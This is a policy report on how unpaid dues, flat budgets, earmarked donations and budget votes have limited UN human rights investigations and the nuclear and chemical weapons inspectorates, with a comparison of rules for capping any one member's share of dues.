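Delays in appointing experts harm a panel's work because its deadlines are fixed. On 29 June 2026 the Council unanimously renewed the group of experts on the Congo until 1 August 2027, with a midterm report due by 30 December and a final one by 15 June, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews DRC sanctions regime* (2026). If a member held up one appointment from August to December on a timetable like that, the group would have to write its midterm report almost without that expert, and the member's only public act would be its vote in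 favour.

The best-known accusations concern Russia. In 2021 diplomats complained that it was holding up appointments to panels on several African countries, including the Central African Republic, where Russian military contractors were fighting for the government. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel on North Korea, which closed at the end of April. Accounts of holds usually come from diplomats on the other side of the dispute, so outsiders cannot easily tell how common holds are. The committee can end a hold by accepting a different candidate, which may be all the objecting member wanted.

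### What the human rights office received

According to Datt's figures, the human rights office received $178.2 million from the regular budget in 2023. The Assembly approved about $195 million for 2024, but the office received only $169.5 million, or 87% of that. It could hire only temporary staff that year.

By June 2025 the office had received 73% of its approved budget for the year. It had 85% of what it needed for core staff salaries, 73% for temporary personnel working on mandated activities and 45% for operating costs. Putting core staff salaries first hurts investigations, which depend on temporary staff, travel and interpreters.

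The 73% was an interim figure. ISHR puts the total for 2025 at about 87% again, presumably because China and other members paid in the autumn, too late to fund field visits earlier in the year. Late that year, Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, said his office was in "survival mode", according to Democracy Without Borders' *UN cuts its human rights budget amid rising violations worldwide*.

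### What stopped

Datt gives the following effects on the office's work and on the bodies it supports.

| Work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activities ordered by the Human Rights Council | – | 17 postponed or cancelled in 2024, and 13 impossible in 2025 or 2026 |
| June 2025 session of the Council | Full length | 2.5 days shorter |
| Treaty committees | Three sessions a year | Two, with some preliminary sessions also cancelled |
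| Independent experts reporting to the Council | Two country visits a year | One |

The numbers in the first row are less alarming than they look because many of the activities were workshops, seminars or panel discussions, which can be postponed with little harm to monitoring.

The cancelled committee sessions are more serious. Treaty committees use sessions to question governments about their records, so a government due for review at a cancelled session avoids the questions for a while, even if it did nothing to obstruct them. The Committee against Torture lost a session at which it would have reviewed several countries. The Human Rights Committee, which oversees the main treaty on civil and political rights, had never before cancelled its third session in its 50-year history, according to its chair.

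Halving country visits has a similar effect. An expert limited to one trip a year has to skip a country they would otherwise have examined in person.

### The Congo commission

The commission of inquiry on the eastern Congo is the clearest case of a monitoring body that states approved but did not fund. The Congolese government itself requested the Human Rights Council's special session of February 2025, with the support of 48 countries, and the Council reached its decision by consensus, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Rights Council Launches Inquiry into Atrocities in Eastern DR Congo*. The Council set up a fact-finding mission that was to start quickly and a commission of three independent members that was to continue the mission's work, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Establishes Fact-Finding Mission on Human Rights Abuses and Violations* (2025).

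An official told Council members in June 2025 that launching the fact-finding mission had taken $1.1 million and left the office with no money to spare for the commission, according to TimesLIVE's *Funding crisis stalls UN probe into possible war crimes in DRC* (2025), a copy of the Reuters report. The High Commissioner had already warned that regular funding for the commission was unlikely before 2026, according to GCHRAGD's *Fact Finding Mission on Eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2025), a summary of a meeting on the mission's work. In a letter to the Council's president that June, Türk (2025) listed the commission first among the activities his office could not deliver in 2025 or 2026.

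During the delay, the Council still received findings from the fact-finding mission, which reported in September 2025 that all parties to the conflict had committed serious violations between January and July, some of which might be international crimes. The report (OHCHR, 2025) recommended setting up the commission promptly. That month, UN News' *DR Congo crisis* (2025) still attributed the commission's absence to the UN's cash crisis.

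The Council then set new dates in a resolution of 7 October, which asked for the three members to be appointed before the end of the year and for a first field visit by January 2026 if possible, according to a press release, *Independent Commission of Inquiry on the human rights situation* (2025). In late October, the Council's president appointed a former UN official from Benin, a war crimes prosecutor and a Togolese human rights lawyer. New Vision's *UN rights council picks DRC probe members after delay* reported that the appointments followed months of delay due to budget shortages.

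The commission had no team. In December 2025 the Deputy High Commissioner told the Council that OHCHR had received no regular budget money to bring in the commission's staff (OHCHR, 2025).

The commission made its first visit to the country in June 2026, 16 months after the Council created it. By the end of that month it had held more than 50 online consultations and more than 30 in-person meetings, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), which republished the human rights office's press release. The commission was too early in its investigation to make any findings.

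The members met victims and officials in Kinshasa, the capital, but did not reach Goma, the eastern city that M23 rebels had seized in early 2025. According to the press release, security and public health conditions there, including an Ebola outbreak, prevented the visit. Full funding would not have removed those obstacles in June 2026.

The commission's chair, Arnauld Akodjenou, blamed the UN's finances for other limits. He listed their effects on deployment, investigations, interpretation, analysis, missions and a lasting presence in the field, according to a transcript of the Council's debate, UNOG Newsroom's *HRC 62* (2026). The European Union told the same meeting that the commission had worked "under difficult circumstances amid the liquidity crisis", according to EU's *HRC 62* (2026).

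Rwanda, which denies backing the M23, challenged the commission's work through its ambassador, who pointed out that Kinshasa is more than 1,500 kilometres from Goma and argued that the commission could not fully carry out its mandate without field visits. The point about evidence is reasonable, though Rwanda has an interest in the result. It also shows an effect of understaffing that does not appear in budget figures. A small team's work is easier to attack, including by states under investigation that had no part in keeping the team small.

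Just before the Council's session in September 2026, an official said that hiring restrictions were still holding the commission back. The office had managed to send a core team to Kinshasa and planned a second mission that month, according to a UN transcript of the meeting. The commission is now active enough to issue public statements, and in early December 2026 it called for the protection of civilians as violence in the east grew worse, according to Radio Okapi's *La Commission d’enquête de l’ONU s’alarme de l’aggravation des violences dans l’Est* (2026). Its full report is due at the Council session of February to April 2027, about two years after the decision to create it.

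For DefendDefenders, the danger extends to the Council itself, whose resolutions "lose their value as they remain unimplemented".

### Sudan, Ukraine and the Palestinian territory

Older investigations already had staff, so their decline is harder to track. Human Rights Watch estimated that inquiries such as those on Sudan, Palestine and Ukraine were working at 30–60% of capacity in July 2025. The estimate is useful but rough, because it gives a single range for several bodies, relies on unnamed reports, and uses "capacity" in a way that could mean staff, money or both. A body at 60% can probably still produce its main report if it drops some lines of inquiry, while one at 30% may have to limit itself to a few incidents.

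A monitoring body can have strong support in the Council and still be short of staff. In October 2026 the Council renewed the fact-finding mission on Sudan for another year by 28 votes to 10, with nine abstentions, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). China voted against and most African members abstained. Renewing the mandate could not lift a hiring freeze.

At the end of 2025, ISHR still described the inquiries on the Congo and Palestine as not fully operational. The Afghanistan mechanism started with 10 of the 14 posts the Secretary-General had requested. In all these cases, a reader of the Council's resolutions would think the UN was investigating more thoroughly than it was.

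### UN80 and the comparison with development

UN80, the Secretary-General's reform and cost-cutting programme, made some of these gaps permanent. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026) reports that some 2,900 posts across the UN disappeared on 1 January 2026. The American mission to the UN counts nearly 2,600, and Global Issues reports that the Secretary-General gave a figure of 3,116 in October 2026. The counts may cover different dates or parts of the organisation.

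Navarro, a financial controller, accepts that the UN has duplicated mandates and could be leaner, but argues that hiring freezes and deferred programmes are signs of insolvency rather than reform. This describes the human rights cuts well. A manager trying to make an office more efficient would cut the posts it needs least. Abolishing the posts a freeze has left empty means cutting those that people happened to leave or that the office had not yet filled.

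The office lost between about 56 and 117 posts, depending on the baseline, and few of them were filled. ISHR gives the higher figure and says it was 16.7% of the total, which implies a starting point of about 700 posts. The office had only about 640 when the Advisory Committee counted its vacancies in late 2025. The larger total seems to come from the Secretary-General's original request for 2026, which included growth. Datt puts the Secretary-General's revised proposal just 44 posts below the 2025 budget, and the Advisory Committee's 12 further cuts would make that 56. This is hard to reconcile with ISHR's statement that nearly all 117 posts were vacant because of the freeze, since a freeze can only affect posts the Assembly has approved.

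ISHR and Datt argue that UN80 treated human rights worse than development. The budget totals below come from Datt and the proposed cuts from ISHR.

| | 2021 budget | 2025 budget | Growth | Share of the 2025 budget | Cut proposed for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | $130 million | $258 million | 99% | 6.9% | 15% |
| Development | $602 million | $697 million | 16% | 18.8% | 11.7% |

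The Secretary-General proposed cutting peace and security by 14.2%, only slightly less than human rights. The proposed percentage cut for development was smaller. Based on 2025 levels, the cuts come to about $39 million for human rights and $82 million for development. If human rights had been cut by the same percentage as development, it would have kept about $8.5 million more, enough to pay for the Congo commission twice.

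The human rights budget nearly doubled in four years, partly because it began to cover new institutions such as one for missing people in Syria. The growth column therefore supports the other side, but much of that growth did not happen in practice, because the office did not receive all the money and could not fill many of its new posts.

More than 40 states made a related argument in a joint statement led by Chile in December 2025. They said that similar percentages hide a "markedly disproportionate" effect, because the human rights section is the smallest of the three and already overstretched. The argument has some merit, since an inquiry with ten investigators that loses two may have nobody left who speaks a particular language, while a department of 500 can usually rearrange its staff. But it applies equally to any other small office, so it supports protecting small teams rather than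 human rights work specifically.

The cuts proposed for 2027 are smaller. The Secretary-General has asked for $40.8 million less than in 2026, and would move more staff to cheaper cities, above all Nairobi, and downgrade 14 senior posts. He told the Fifth Committee that early planning, voluntary departures and reassignments had made the effect of the earlier cuts on staff "much smaller than what could be imagined". For the investigations, though, it matters less whether an abolished post was already empty, because either way nobody is left to do its work.

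### Which losses came from targeting

| Loss | Main cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activities postponed in 2024, and sessions and visits cut in 2025 | General cash shortage | Strong, because the cuts affected nearly every kind of human rights work |
| Late start of the Congo commission | General cash shortage | Strong, because the Council agreed by consensus and the Congo wanted the inquiry |
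| Four of the 14 posts requested for Afghanistan | The Advisory Committee's refusal | Strong on who refused, weak on why |
| Posts abolished under UN80 | A cash shortage, then a decision to remove vacancies | Fairly strong, though the baseline is disputed |
| Sanctions experts kept waiting | One member's objection | Clear as a procedure, hard to document case by case |

The general shortage took away far more money than the targeted cuts. Votes to defund named investigations removed no money, and the Advisory Committee never recommended cutting more than 4.0% from any budget between 2021 and 2025. The shortage cost the human rights office 13% of its approved budget in 2024 alone.

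The kind of work that stopped also suggests a general shortage. ISHR's list of postponed subjects includes cyberbullying, domestic violence, adolescent pregnancy and access for people with disabilities. Many were priorities of developing countries, and a state trying to protect itself from investigation would have had little reason to have them postponed.

Comparing posts gives less support to the "general shortage" explanation. The Advisory Committee opposed about 40% of the new posts that the office requested over five budgets, and a refusal lasts longer than a shortage of cash. The two causes also reinforce each other, because unpaid dues create vacancies that opponents of an investigation can then cite when arguing against its posts. In 2025 Eritrea used the crisis more directly, citing it in an unsuccessful attempt to end the Council's scrutiny of Eritrea's own record, according to Human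 Rights Watch.

A government that wants weaker monitoring therefore benefits from a cash crisis it did not cause, so knowing states' motives helps little in finding a fix. Full and prompt payment would have prevented most of the losses in the table, including several welcomed by states hostile to monitoring.

### Voluntary money and earmarking

Voluntary contributions seem large enough to cover unpaid dues. In 2024 the human rights office received $269.4 million from donors, while its regular funding fell $25.9 million short. The Congo commission's entire budget of about $3.9 million is less than 1.5% of those donations.

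But donors had earmarked most of the money, $175.3 million, and the office could not move it to an inquiry they had not chosen. The office had more freedom with the other $94.1 million, but that also had to fund everything else the regular budget did not cover. Datt adds that the office regularly misses its fundraising targets.

Voluntary income has been falling along with dues. It was $281.5 million in 2023, and in June 2025 the office told Reuters that the year's contributions were down by $60 million. One reason is that the same governments supply both kinds of money. Datt estimates that the office could lose nearly a fifth of its budget if the United States paid neither its dues nor its voluntary contributions. A second source of income gives little protection against losing a major payer that is also a major donor.

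Earmarking reduces the office's independence even when the money arrives. It probably affects which countries the office examines more than what it concludes about them, but the choice of country matters a great deal to a monitoring body. If the Council orders inquiries into two countries whose cases it considers equally serious, and donors will pay for only one, the other government escapes scrutiny.

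In 2021, China and Russia proposed moving 17 Council resolutions onto voluntary funding, which would have put the inquiries on Myanmar, Syria and Ethiopia in this position. Western governments have contributed to the problem too. According to Datt, a growing number of them have earmarked more of their donations in recent years, although the overall earmarked share fell from 70% in 2023 to 65% in 2024.

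Earmarking is understandable, since a parliament is more willing to approve money if it knows what the money will buy. But the office must then plan around many separate promises. Datt reports that the office is often unsure whether it can renew contracts or keep core staff, including those who support investigations. An inquiry that replaces late dues with yearly donations may therefore still be unable to offer investigators more than short contracts.

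## Budgets of the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates

In June 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told its governing board that the Agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). A month earlier, UN officials had forecast that cash for the UN's regular budget would run out at about the same time. The IAEA, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, has its own founding treaty and budget, and the UN's Fifth Committee has no say over its spending. But the two largest contributors to the IAEA are also the two largest contributors to the UN.

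Two other inspectorates have their own budgets. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance with the chemical weapons ban that took effect in 1997. A preparatory commission in Vienna runs a worldwide network of stations for detecting nuclear test explosions. Most of the network is working, although the test ban treaty has never taken effect. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so.

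### Who adopts the budgets and who pays

| | IAEA | OPCW | Test ban commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts the budget | The General Conference of all members, on the recommendation of a 35-state Board of Governors | The Conference of the States Parties, on the recommendation of a 41-state Executive Council | The commission itself, in which all 187 signatories sit |
| Majority | Two-thirds in both bodies | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds |
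| When a member loses its vote | When it owes two years' dues | When it owes two years' dues | When it has not paid a bill in full within a year |

Under the IAEA's Statute, the annual General Conference may approve the Board's budget or send it back with recommendations, but cannot rewrite it. A state therefore cannot propose from the floor that one inspection receive no money, a tactic Russia uses at the UN each December.

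All three organisations divide their costs among member states on scales fairly close to the UN's. The United States and China together owe about 45% of the IAEA's dues, or roughly $250 million a year (John Carlson and John Tilemann, *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, 2026). They owe 42% of the UN's regular budget, so the IAEA depends on them slightly more than the UN does.

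### Four decades of restraint at the IAEA

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, the same as for 2025. The Agency had proposed an increase equal to inflation (zero real growth), but its members agreed only to keep the budget flat (zero nominal growth), according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The Agency had put its price adjustment at 3.8% a year, so it will have about €17 million less than it asked for in 2026 and €34 million less in 2027. If prices rise as expected, the 2027 budget will buy about 7% less than the 2025 one did.

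Carlson and Tilemann trace this policy to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the main Western contributors. In the 1980s the Group began to press for zero real growth in budgets across the UN system, regardless of each organisation's work, and later for zero nominal growth. Members have made exceptions for the IAEA, including a real increase for inspections in 2003 and a revised budget in 2023 that covered part of the cost of high inflation. But the Agency's workload has grown much faster than its budget. It gained 20 members in ten years and now applies safeguards (inspections and related checks) to a record amount of nuclear material.

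Most of the governments behind this policy want strong nuclear inspections, so it is better described as austerity than as an attack on the inspectors. It resembles the Western support for zero budget growth that limits the UN human rights office.

The two-thirds rule would let a large majority adopt a bigger budget over the objections of a few big payers, but in practice members prefer consensus. In a May 2026 statement, the EU warned that repeated zero nominal growth budgets were cuts in real terms that the Agency could not absorb indefinitely, but it still supported the draft budget for 2027 "in the spirit of consensus". This was probably sensible, because if the other members outvoted the United States and China, those two would owe 45% of the increase and the vote would not make them pay it.

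### Late dues at the IAEA

The Agency ran short of cash in 2023, recovered when members paid in 2024, and had cash problems again by November 2025. At a board meeting that month, the EU cited the Director General's warning of a "serious liquidity situation" and said every EU member had paid in full. In May 2026 the EU put unpaid dues at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 bill, and called the increase unprecedented. The EU did not name the debtors, but the American share of the bill is about a quarter, or some €110 million, so a single missed American payment could account for most of the debt.

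By June, more than half of the members had not paid for 2026, including some of the largest contributors. The crisis continued in September, when Carlson and Tilemann wrote that both the United States and China had increasingly failed to pay on time. They call the delays "bullying behaviour". That goes beyond the evidence, at least for China, whose reasons for paying late are as unclear in Vienna as in New York.

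The missing money took a long time to affect the Agency's work. It used 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, while the UN human rights office received about 87% of what the Assembly had approved. Much of the difference is probably because the IAEA started the year with sound finances and the UN started it with a deficit.

The Agency has little cash in reserve. Its Working Capital Fund has stood at about €15 million for years, enough for 12 or 13 days of spending. The EU supports a proposal to raise it to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million, which would cover a month. A year without American dues would leave a gap of about three months.

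Carlson and Tilemann think the threat of losing voting rights has been enough to prevent long defaults at the IAEA. As at the UN, the threat does not stop large contributors from paying many months late, and the Agency then has to postpone or drop work.

### Voluntary money for nuclear inspections

The Agency has filled some of the gap with voluntary contributions. Its budget lists "unfunded" activities, which members have approved but which will go ahead only if someone donates the money. The table shows 2026 operating costs and excludes large capital projects.

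| Work | Regular budget | Unfunded | Unfunded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | €150.1 million | €33.5 million | 18% |
| Other verification | €3.2 million | €5.0 million | 61% |
| Nuclear security | €7.3 million | €43.0 million | 85% |
| All IAEA programmes | €436.1 million | €159.4 million | 27% |

Routine inspections therefore depend mainly on dues, while the IAEA's work to protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage depends almost entirely on donors. The IAEA is legally required to carry out safeguards under its agreements with individual states, so its managers have a strong reason to fund safeguards first.

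Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted much closer monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement required, and the IAEA estimated the extra cost at €9.2 million a year. The Agency's regular budget was not growing in real terms and could not cover this, so the Agency asked for voluntary contributions. It later moved about half of the cost into the regular budget.

The arrangement worked, partly because the sum was small and several governments badly wanted the deal to succeed. But the deal was meant to last many years, and it depended on donors who could stop paying in any year. Carlson and Tilemann also warn that such funding can give donors too much influence and make the Agency look less neutral. That risk is greatest when the donors are in a dispute with the country under inspection.

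The United States can make voluntary contributions even when its dues are late. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a schedule of American government spending, lists $95 million for the IAEA in an account separate from the one that pays dues. That is not far below what the United States owes in dues each year. Paying this way still supports nuclear inspections but gives a government more control over which work it funds.

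Inspectors left Iran after the attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, and most inspections there stopped for reasons other than money. The Director General told the Board in June 2026 that the Agency had had no access to the damaged sites since the attacks and could not verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). The Agency had halted all field work in Iran in February 2026 because of the fighting, and had only just resumed inspections at one power plant. Even if states had paid their dues in full, inspectors would not have got into the other sites.

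### The OPCW votes on its investigation team

The OPCW faced a more direct attack on its budget, which began with a Security Council veto. From 2015, a joint UN-OPCW team investigated who had used chemical weapons in Syria. According to *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019), the team blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the extension of the team's mandate.

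The team's supporters turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. At a special session in June 2018, Britain led a proposal to let the organisation identify the users of chemical weapons itself. The proposal easily won the required two-thirds majority, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia-Backed Move to Curb Powers of Chemical Weapons Watchdog Fails*. The new Investigation and Identification Team was to have about ten members. TASS, the Russian state news agency, put the increase in the 2019 budget at more than €2 million, about 3% of the OPCW's annual spending at the time.

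Russia and its allies tried to stop the team at the annual conference that November. Russia and China first proposed a draft that would have postponed investigations until a group of experts had reviewed the June decision. Iran and Russia then proposed amendments to remove the team's funding from the budget. In the *Statement by Georgy Kalamanov* (2018), Russia's deputy trade minister confirmed that his country had co-sponsored the Iranian proposal. When the amendments failed, opponents voted against the whole budget, and they did so again the following year.

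| Date | Question | Votes on the team's side | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Give the OPCW power to identify users | 82 | 24 |
| November 2018 | Postpone the investigations | 82 | 30 |
| November 2018 | Adopt the 2019 budget | 99 | 27 |
| November 2019 | Adopt the 2020 budget | 106 | 19 |

The figures for the 2020 budget come from Qantara's *Russia loses bid to block new Syria chemical weapons probe* (2019).

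The team survived because members could put the budget to a vote. The OPCW's Executive Council normally agrees the budget by consensus before the conference meets, but in 2018 Russia refused to accept a draft that included the team. Compulsory consensus would have given Russia a veto, and the other members would have had to drop the team or go without a budget. In a vote, Russia needed more than a third of the votes cast to defeat the draft. With 99 votes in favour, it needed 50 against and got 27. In 2019 it needed 54 and got 19.

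It also helped that the draft budget already included the team's money. Its supporters only had to pass the budget as it stood, whereas in the Fifth Committee they usually have to reverse a cut first. The same budget funded the rest of the OPCW's work, and Qantara reported that a defeat in 2019 could have left the entire organisation unable to operate. States that had doubts about the team still wanted the OPCW to go on destroying chemical weapons and inspecting factories. Russia seems to have felt this pressure too, since Kalamanov assured the conference that "we are not trying to 'kill' the budget".

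The same arrangement would be dangerous if the opponents had a third of the votes, because they could then hold up the entire budget over a team that accounts for 3% of it.

Beyond protecting Syria, the opponents had an argument for consensus. The OPCW had relied on it for two decades, and a state is more likely to let inspectors in if it feels that it has a say in how they work. In *India's Explanation of Vote on three Amendments moved by Iran and Russia* (2018), from its embassy in the Netherlands, India expressed hope that a working group could rebuild consensus and overcome the divisions over the team. Voting did strain the OPCW. The treaty's review conference that month failed to agree on a final document for the first time, and *Chemical and biological security threats*, from the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes "high levels of institutional stress"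 at the organisation during 2019.

But a delay would have suited Syria, and Russia had already used its veto to end the previous inquiry. In its first report, published in April 2020, the new team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The team probably would not have produced this report without the budget votes.

Opponents who lose a budget vote can still try to use up an investigation's money. Four days after the 2018 vote, Russia and Syria said that rebels had carried out a chlorine attack near Aleppo, and Syria asked the OPCW to investigate. Western governments said that the attack was staged or that the evidence was unreliable. Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher, told Sanders-Zakre that requests like this could be a trap, because the OPCW would have to spend limited resources on false incidents. The OPCW would also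 find it hard to refuse such requests, since some of the allegations might be true.

### The test ban commission and American money

The test ban commission had a budget of $139.31 million and 340 staff in 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). It had spent the equivalent of more than $3.1 billion since 1997, about 80% of it on verification. In late 2025, its members adopted a zero nominal growth budget for 2026 and 2027.

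A budget that does not grow is a problem for a network of ageing equipment. At the end of 2025 the commission had installed 301 of the 321 planned monitoring stations. It had kept costs down by using major equipment for longer than planned, but the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) warns that running equipment beyond its useful life is "not viable". The EU raised the same concern about the stations in a June 2026 statement. When money is short, the human rights office loses investigators within months, but a seismic station may keep sending data for years after its owner has put off replacing it. Governments can therefore easily think they have saved money when they have only delayed spending it.

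The network's design limits how much it depends on dues, because the countries that host the 120 auxiliary seismic stations are responsible for running and maintaining them, either at their own expense or with donated help. In 2024 these stations supplied 84% of the data they were supposed to, about the same as the underwater stations that the commission maintains. The auxiliary stations can keep working if one large payer stops paying its dues, although a poor host country may not be able to afford repairs.

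The United States signed the test ban treaty in 1996 and never ratified it, but as a signatory it still owes dues to the treaty's commission. From 2001 the Bush administration, which opposed the treaty, declined to pay for preparations for on-site inspections, which can take place only once the treaty is in force. It still supported the monitoring stations, whose data help the United States detect foreign tests. This is an unusually clear case of a state paying for the part of a treaty organisation that serves its own interests.

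The United States also fell behind on its overall dues. The Washington Times (2007) reported that by May 2007 it owed $38 million and had lost its vote in the test ban commission. Its share was then nearly a quarter of an annual budget of about $100 million. A member can keep its vote at the UN by paying part of what it owes, but the commission requires full payment within a year.

The stricter rule took away the American vote without the kind of crisis that paralysed the General Assembly in 1964. It had less effect on American behaviour, since a government that does not want the organisation to succeed has little reason to value its vote. According to The Washington Times, most of the political appointees handling the matter seemed untroubled. Officials in Vienna worried more that other countries would follow the American example and stop paying.

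The United States was again behind on its contributions at the end of 2025. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 104 states that had paid in full for the year by 31 December, including Russia and the United Kingdom but not the United States. In June 2026 the EU urged all signatories to pay and asked the commission's staff to keep sharing their contingency plans. Members had not yet agreed on an updated 2027 budget.

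The United States continued to provide technical help in the meantime. It has donated analysis software, on which the commission is basing its new system, and has contributed in kind to work on detecting radioactive gases. As at the IAEA, late dues do not mean the United States has lost interest in the results.

### Inspections without a common budget

The United States and Russia avoided the problem of unpaid dues by sending their own officials to inspect each other instead of setting up a shared inspectorate. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, let each side make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. Each government paid its own inspectors' salaries. The two sides had a joint commission for discussing disputes but no shared fund, so neither could weaken the other's inspectors by withholding money.

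But each side could refuse to admit the other's inspectors. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that Western sanctions prevented its own from travelling, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in New START. Inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia had ended the inspections completely and at no cost, whereas no state has ended IAEA inspections by paying late.

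Both sides had a reason to keep the system going, because a government that closed its bases to inspectors also lost access to the other side's. This worked for about nine years and failed when relations collapsed over Ukraine. An international inspectorate can also lose access, as the IAEA has in Iran, but it can keep working in other countries and report publicly on what it can no longer inspect.

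Having states inspect one another is also hard to extend beyond a few powerful states. If 180 states did so, each would need an inspection service able to cover 179 countries, and very few could afford one. The others would have to rely on what a rival or an ally told them. New START did not cover China. In testimony to the US Senate, the State Department official DiNanno (2026) argued that China had used the limits on the United States and Russia to begin expanding its own arsenal. The treaty may not have caused the expansion, but its inspectors had no right to examine it.

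### Separate budgets, majority votes and technical standing

Separate budgets have helped the inspectorates more with staffing than with cash. In 2025 the test ban commission reduced its vacancy rate to 5%, while 29% of posts at the human rights office were empty. The inspectorates do not need the Advisory Committee's approval for new posts, and UN hiring freezes do not apply to them. But like UNESCO, they cannot spread a loss across other bodies. If the United States pays nothing, the IAEA has to absorb the loss of about a quarter of its dues within its nuclear work.

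Majority voting made the clearest difference, but the opposing states paid fairly little. Under the 2019 UN scale, which the OPCW follows closely, Russia's share was about 2.4% and China's about 12%. The United States, the largest contributor, supported the team. The votes show that a majority can protect an investigation from states that object to it, but not what would have happened if the largest contributor had objected and stopped paying. Voting would be much less useful at the IAEA and the test ban commission, where the main problems are late payment and flat budgets.

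The inspectorates' technical standing has helped to keep governments interested, but it has not made them pay their dues on time. A seismic station or a uranium measurement is easier to defend than an inquiry into a government's conduct, and the donated software and voluntary contributions suggest that Washington values the information. In October 2026, however, Stricker wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) that two leading nonproliferation agencies faced limits on their American funding, although the State Department had identified them as directly advancing national security.

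Technical standing also does not protect inspectors whose findings assign blame. Russia accepted OPCW budgets by consensus for years, while the organisation's experts determined only whether chemical weapons had been used. It began voting against the budgets when the organisation gained the power to identify those responsible.

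## Rules on dues that limit what one member can withhold

An organisation's founding states cannot force a future government to pay, but they can limit the damage it does by refusing. They need to settle the rules early, because a large member that already owes money has a say in any new rules for collecting arrears. The Asian-Pacific Postal Union considered this point when it reviewed its own rules, and its *Management of Future Arrears* (2025) says it is better to have a system ready than to design one under pressure.

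### A lower ceiling on any one share

The UN has lowered its ceiling several times. In a 1972 debate in the UN's Fifth Committee, a delegate recalled that the General Assembly had cut the largest contributor's share first to 33.33% and then to 30%, despite objections to having a maximum at all. The ceiling was 25% by the 1990s and is now 22%, which the Assembly kept for 2025–2027.

Palme (1985), in *Statement by Prime Minister Olof Palme of Sweden*, told the Assembly that distributing dues more evenly would make the UN "less dependent on contributions from any single member State". He accepted that other countries would have to pay more. He gave no figure in the speech and only offered to discuss the idea, though later writers often credit him with proposing a 10% cap, as IPS's *Is it Time to End Cheque Book Diplomacy at the UN?* (2018) does. Gautam (2017), a former deputy head of UNICEF,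 revived the idea in *Responding to US Budget Cuts for United Nations* after the first Trump administration proposed cuts. He thought the UN's friends should treat the cuts as a reason to make it less dependent on American money.

A 10% cap would now lower both the US bill and China's, since China's rate is 20.004% (United Nations, 2026). The two countries' combined share of the budget would fall from 42% to 20%, and the other members' share would rise from 58% to 80%. If the other members split the increase in proportion to their current rates, each would pay about 38% more. France's share would rise from 3.9% to 5.3%, which is roughly $50 million more a year. But a complete US default would then cost the UN a tenth of its budget instead of more than a fifth.

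A ceiling does not stop several large payers from withholding at the same time or make any of them more willing to pay. The United States won the reduction to 22% after running up large arrears, and in 2025 it still paid nothing towards the regular budget. Lowering a ceiling during a dispute also rewards the withholding state, which is a good reason to start with a low one.

### Shares based on activity

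The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, bases its dues mainly on the tonnage of the merchant ships registered in each country, so its largest payers are very different from those of the UN itself. Liberia's registry has more than 17% of the world fleet by tonnage and Panama's has 13%, according to LISCR (2026), the Liberian registry. The United States has a small merchant fleet under its own flag, so withholding its dues would barely affect the IMO's budget.

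But the IMO still depends on a few members, and a 17% share is not far below the UN's ceiling. The shares can also change quickly, because many shipowners can choose their flag. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* reports that Panama's registered tonnage fell by 3.9% in a year while Liberia's grew by 6.1%. The International Hydrographic Organization, which coordinates sea charting, deals with this by fixing its tonnage table for three years at a time, according to IHO's *Preparation of the Table of Tonnages*.

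An activity scale would suit an inspectorate less well. If a state's dues rose with the amount of nuclear material or the number of factories it declared, the state could save money by declaring less. The scale would also tend to make the inspectorate depend most on the states with the most to inspect.

### Chosen classes at the ITU

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards, lets its members choose how much to pay. A member picks a class from one-sixteenth of a unit to 40 units or more, but only the poorest countries and a few others may use the two lowest classes. Each unit costs 318,000 Swiss francs a year, according to a letter to members from the ITU (2025).

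The result is much flatter than the UN scale. The units in the table come from ITU's *Contributory Units* (2026).

| | ITU units, 2024–2027 | Share of all ITU units | Share of the UN regular budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 | 9.8% | 22% |
| France | 21 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| China | 20 | 5.6% | 20% |
| Russia | 15 | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Japan and Germany also pay more than China, with 30 and 25 units. If the United States paid nothing, the ITU would lose 11.1 million francs, or about 7% of its 2026 budget of 160.1 million francs. Part of that budget comes from sources other than states.

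The ITU constitution lets members choose how much they contribute but limits how fast they can cut. Members choose a class at a conference held every four years, and a state that doesn't choose keeps its old class. Except after a disaster or similar event, a state with three or more units can cut them by at most 15% at a time. The United States could therefore drop about five of its 35 units at one conference, which would reduce the ITU's total units by about 1.4%. It would need roughly four such cuts to halve its contribution.

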